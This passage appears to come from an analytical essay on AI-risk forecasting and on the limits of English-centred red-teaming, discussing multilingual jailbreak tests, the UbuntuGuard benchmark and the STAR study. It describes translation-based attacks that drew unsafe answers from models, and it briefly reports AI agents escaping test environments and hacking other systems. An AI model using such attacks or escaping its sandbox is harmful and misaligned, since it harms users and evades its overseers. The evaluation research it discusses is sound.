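The METR question did the most to bring the sides together, but the effect was small. The researchers' example pairs a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2% with a worried participant who put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, their estimates would become 0.22% and 30.5%, and the gap would grow to about 30 points. If it didn't, the worried participant's estimate would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. A compromise between their forecasts puts the chance of the discovery at 22%, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, only one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers used, the question removes about 5% of the disagreement.

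Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the case where nothing happens, and even then the two sides would have to agree that nothing had happened. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the wording of some criteria confusing, and argued that one would be much harder than the rest for a large model to meet if it needs specialised hardware.

One participant suggested a survey about the longer term, which the organisers hadn't planned. It showed that the groups were much closer than their main estimates implied. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next 1,000 years, compared with 40% for the worried group. The groups disagreed mostly about timing. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's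 was 2045.

Small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. All 29 had completed their projects, so the survey missed any pairs who gave up or fell out.

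### What has happened since

Most of the answers are due in 2030, but the answer to one question is in substance already yes. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the worried group 10%. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a solution in September 2026, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, to the prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

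Both groups had thought this unlikely, the worried group slightly more so, but neither had expected to learn much from it about the risk of existential catastrophe. The median sceptic rated the question worthless for that purpose, and the median worried participant gave it 0.3% of the maximum score. It was a good question about what AI can do, but people can agree about the mathematics and still disagree about the danger.

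Another question may be harder to settle. The sceptics estimated a 5% chance, and the worried group a 30% chance, that a developer would try to disable a costly AI system after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. In December 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. Whether these cases count depends on what the agents were trying to do, how much the AI systems cost, and whether either company then tried to disable them.

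### Searching a list and adding to it

Most people in the collaboration knew the existing debate about AI risk well. Critics who are less familiar with that debate may be better at noticing harms that neither side has discussed.

AI models can now do much of the attacking in red teaming. Several studies have found that they discover more faults than people do, faster and more cheaply. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that these results don't imply that human testers are becoming unnecessary, as some readers conclude. An automated attacker works from a list of harms that somebody wrote, and it can search that list very thoroughly without detecting that anything is missing.

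Suppose a model has 100 serious faults and the list covers 60 of them. If people find half of the listed faults, they will find 30, while an automated attacker that finds 90% will find 54. Even a perfect attacker could find only 60. If somebody extends the list to cover 70 faults, the attacker that finds 90% will find 63. Gaikwad therefore wants researchers to measure how well a method searches a list separately from how quickly it adds new kinds of harm.

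Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, takes one precedent from cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers mostly judged a system by its mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that thieves had rarely broken codes and had instead exploited badly built systems and careless procedures. Later in the 1990s, researchers showed that a device could leak its secrets through hardware errors and physical signs such as the time it took to calculate. Decades of work on better mathematical attacks had not led to these discoveries.

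Gaikwad credits people from outside the original community. This seems only partly right, because the papers on timing and hardware errors appeared at CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT, two of the field's main conferences. A field may not need complete outsiders if it has members with unusual interests and publishes their work.

The other precedents are medical. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so researchers worked out doses and side effects mostly from men. Manufacturers likewise calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

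In both medical cases, fixing the problem required someone with the authority to act as well as someone with the idea. The agency had openly excluded women to protect them, and reversing this took a new guideline. Researchers had documented the effect of skin colour on oximeters by 2005, fifteen years before the study that got wide attention. AI testers from a neglected region could be overlooked in the same way if they publish findings about a new kind of harm and no developer or regulator has to respond.

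### Seventy-five requests in six languages

Gaikwad also ran a small test of Llama 3.1 8B with 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English-language safety benchmark. The model gave no unsafe answers in English. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests, or 9.3%. It gave unsafe answers more often when requests included background material (24 of 125) than when they were plain (11 of 250).

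The test covers one small model. A program translated the requests, and another small model judged whether the answers were safe. For Yoruba, six of the 25 requests with background material got answers labelled unsafe, but no Yoruba speaker checked them. Gaikwad left out 25 requests for copyrighted text because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba. That was sensible, since a model shouldn't get credit for safety for lacking an ability.

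The 375 requests aren't independent either, because they are the same 75 in five languages. As few as ten of those 75 could account for all 35 unsafe answers. It is fairer to compare each request with its own translation. Eight requests got safe answers in English but unsafe ones in Swahili, and none did the reverse. If language made no difference, the chance of all eight going that way would be 1 in 256. So the difference is unlikely to be luck, though it could still come from mistakes by the translator or the judge.

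The bigger limitation is that nobody added a new kind of harm to the test. Gaikwad took the requests from an existing list, and machines translated them and judged the answers. The results support the claim that English benchmarks can miss failures in other languages. They also show that machines can detect those failures once somebody thinks of testing in Yoruba, but not whether machines could identify a category of harm missing from the list.

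Another study that Gaikwad cites comes closer to an example of a missing category. Researchers had 118 people in India and the United States write with an AI assistant. The assistant made their writing more Western in style, and it helped the Americans more. A benchmark of dangerous requests would never reveal these effects, because the participants asked for and received ordinary help.

### Questions from 155 African experts

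*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for African languages, is the clearest attempt to start from outsiders' knowledge. It uses questions that 155 doctors, teachers, religious leaders, lawyers and other experts wrote in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. Google had gathered 8,091 of these questions in an earlier project. One is about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks.

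For each of the experts' questions that Abdullahi and colleagues selected, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should behave. Two other models wrote a conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate put everything into African languages. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell which conversations break the rules. Companies use models as guards in this way, to check a chatbot's output before it reaches the user.

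These are some of the scores, out of 100, which fall if a model misses violations or raises false alarms:

| Model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98 | 83 | 81 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| PolyGuard | 58 | 61 | 61 |
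| Llama Guard 3 | 50 | 45 | 38 |

Fourteen of the 15 models did worse when everything was in an African language instead of English. The exception, PolyGuard, was built to work in many languages. A company that checked only the English scores could easily think a guard was ready for Nigeria or Kenya when it wasn't. The scores are also a reason to be careful with Gaikwad's count, because that test used a smaller version of Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

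The conversations in the English column also come from the experts' questions, and the seven general-purpose models scored between 94 and 99 on them. This suggests that the models had little trouble with African subjects when given the rules in English. The drop in the other columns mostly reflects language, including any mistakes by Google Translate. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model would come up with the rules on its own, which is where local knowledge may matter most.

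The filtering also removed much of the material for some languages. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped translations that scored below 70% for quality, which was reasonable because garbled questions aren't a useful test. They kept all 435 Swahili test items but only 98 of 388 in Igbo, and none of the 261 in Tumbuka, a language of Malawi. Speakers of languages that machines translate badly probably need such a test most, but this one has the fewest questions for them.

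The experts' questions fall under five themes: misinformation, stereotypes, hate speech, public interest and expert advice. All five would be familiar on an American company's list. The experts seem to have contributed new cases more than new categories. New cases can be very useful, because a general rule against health misinformation helps little if nobody knows which false beliefs are common in Nigeria.

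More regional tests have followed. *AfriGuard* (2026) covers safety and refusals in African languages and cites another new benchmark, TukaBench, while *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) is a case study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Researchers are now testing models in African languages, but the four teams can't require a developer to run their tests.

### People who attack and people who judge

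Gaikwad cites *STAR* as evidence that testers find the failures their background has prepared them for. Its results only partly support this. In *STAR*, Weidinger and colleagues had 225 people try to make a model break rules, including rules against hate speech and stereotypes. Half of the attacks on a given group came from its own members and half from other people. The members did not succeed significantly more often than the others.

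Background mattered more when people judged the results. Members of the group under attack thought the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other judges. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members were more likely to object to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while other judges objected more often when a model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

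A developer that recruits diverse attackers but has its usual staff rate the answers may lose much of the benefit. In *STAR*, when two judges disagreed strongly, a third person read their reasons before giving a rating. This is better than a majority vote if only a few judges recognise an insult, because those judges can explain it.

The testers still couldn't add a subject. They worked in English and could choose the topic of a conversation, but a program assigned them the rule to test from a company's content policy. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that testers elsewhere could, for example, replace race with caste, but someone would have to know that caste matters and have permission to change the instructions.

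### Could incident reports or AI models fill the gaps?

Developers can also learn about a harm their evaluations missed when it occurs after release and someone reports it, and this probably works to some extent. In 2023, researchers got harmful answers from GPT-4 for 79% of the requests they translated into less common languages. Gaikwad takes the much lower 9.3% as a sign that developers have fixed many such problems.

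That comparison exaggerates the progress, even apart from the different models and requests. The 79% includes every request that worked in at least one of several languages. Counted the same way, Gaikwad's result would be between 13% and 47%, depending on how often the same requests succeeded in different languages.

Public incident databases depend mostly on English-language news, so they record more harms from English-speaking countries and fewer from remote or marginalised communities. Fixing reported problems faster doesn't help people whose problems are never recorded. Incident reports also suit sudden events better than gradual changes, because someone who slowly stops making their own decisions, for example, has no single incident to report.

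Developers could reduce the language gap fairly cheaply by accepting complaints in the languages their users speak and publishing the number received from each country. Gaventa's warning about silence in Appalachia also applies to these complaints. If a company's chatbot has millions of users in Nigeria but the company receives almost no complaints from there, it should suspect its reporting system before assuming the model is safe.

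AI models might fill some gaps too. Gaikwad thinks noticing a missing harm usually takes familiarity with the place where it happens. But models are trained on far more text about Nigeria than most people who write benchmarks in California have read, and they can suggest harms when prompted.

In most of the examples so far, though, people had already chosen the subject. GPT-5 wrote rules for UbuntuGuard after an expert had supplied the concern. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues examined whether language models could organise a dispute between scientists and propose experiments to test it, but people had already decided what the dispute was about. A model also can't easily report harms that nobody has written about, which are the ones existing lists are most likely to miss.

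Gaikwad accepts that the argument would fail if an automated attacker with an English-based list found local harms as often as local people do. To test this, researchers could ask a leading model and a group of Nigerian nurses to list ways a medical chatbot might hurt patients, mix the two lists, and have other nurses judge which items are real, serious and missing from current benchmarks. If the model did as well as the nurses, developers could extend their lists cheaply and would have no good reason to leave them short.

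### Who picks the critics

Inviting critics gives them some influence over the questions, but the organisers usually decide who counts as a critic. This table shows who made the main choices in each project:

| Project | Who chose the people | Who set the subject | Who settled the final questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues' collaboration | The institute, with recommendations from its funder | The institute | The institute's staff |
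| The study by Weidinger and colleagues | Google DeepMind | A company's content policy | A program that combined rules, groups and other settings |
| The benchmark by Abdullahi and colleagues | Google's earlier project | The experts, within Google's project | The researchers, using AI models |
| Gaikwad's test | Nobody | HarmBench's designers | Gaikwad |

Open Philanthropy, which funded the debate about AI risk, also had a large role in it. Its staff recommended people for the worried group, and its researchers would help decide some disputed answers. This was practical because they knew the field well. Both groups were debating existential catastrophe, so someone who thought the subject distracted attention from discrimination or low pay had no obvious place in either.

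Selection can also favor agreeable critics. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for people who would be collaborative, and moderators stepped in when discussions became too combative. Anyone running an eight-week project would want this, but the people with the most unusual objections may not be the easiest to work with. Companies that choose their own embedded evaluators are also tempted to pick agreeable people, and they have more to lose from a difficult evaluator.

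Gaikwad did not need an invitation to run the test, which took about two hours on a laptop. Anyone can repeat it with other languages, but only because the model was free to download and the test needed no information from inside a company.

Organisers could give up some of their control over who takes part. For example, a developer could let a Kenyan nurses' association name its own testers and choose 50 questions, which the developer could correct for clarity but not remove. The developer would still choose the association, but not the individual critics or which of their worries to test.
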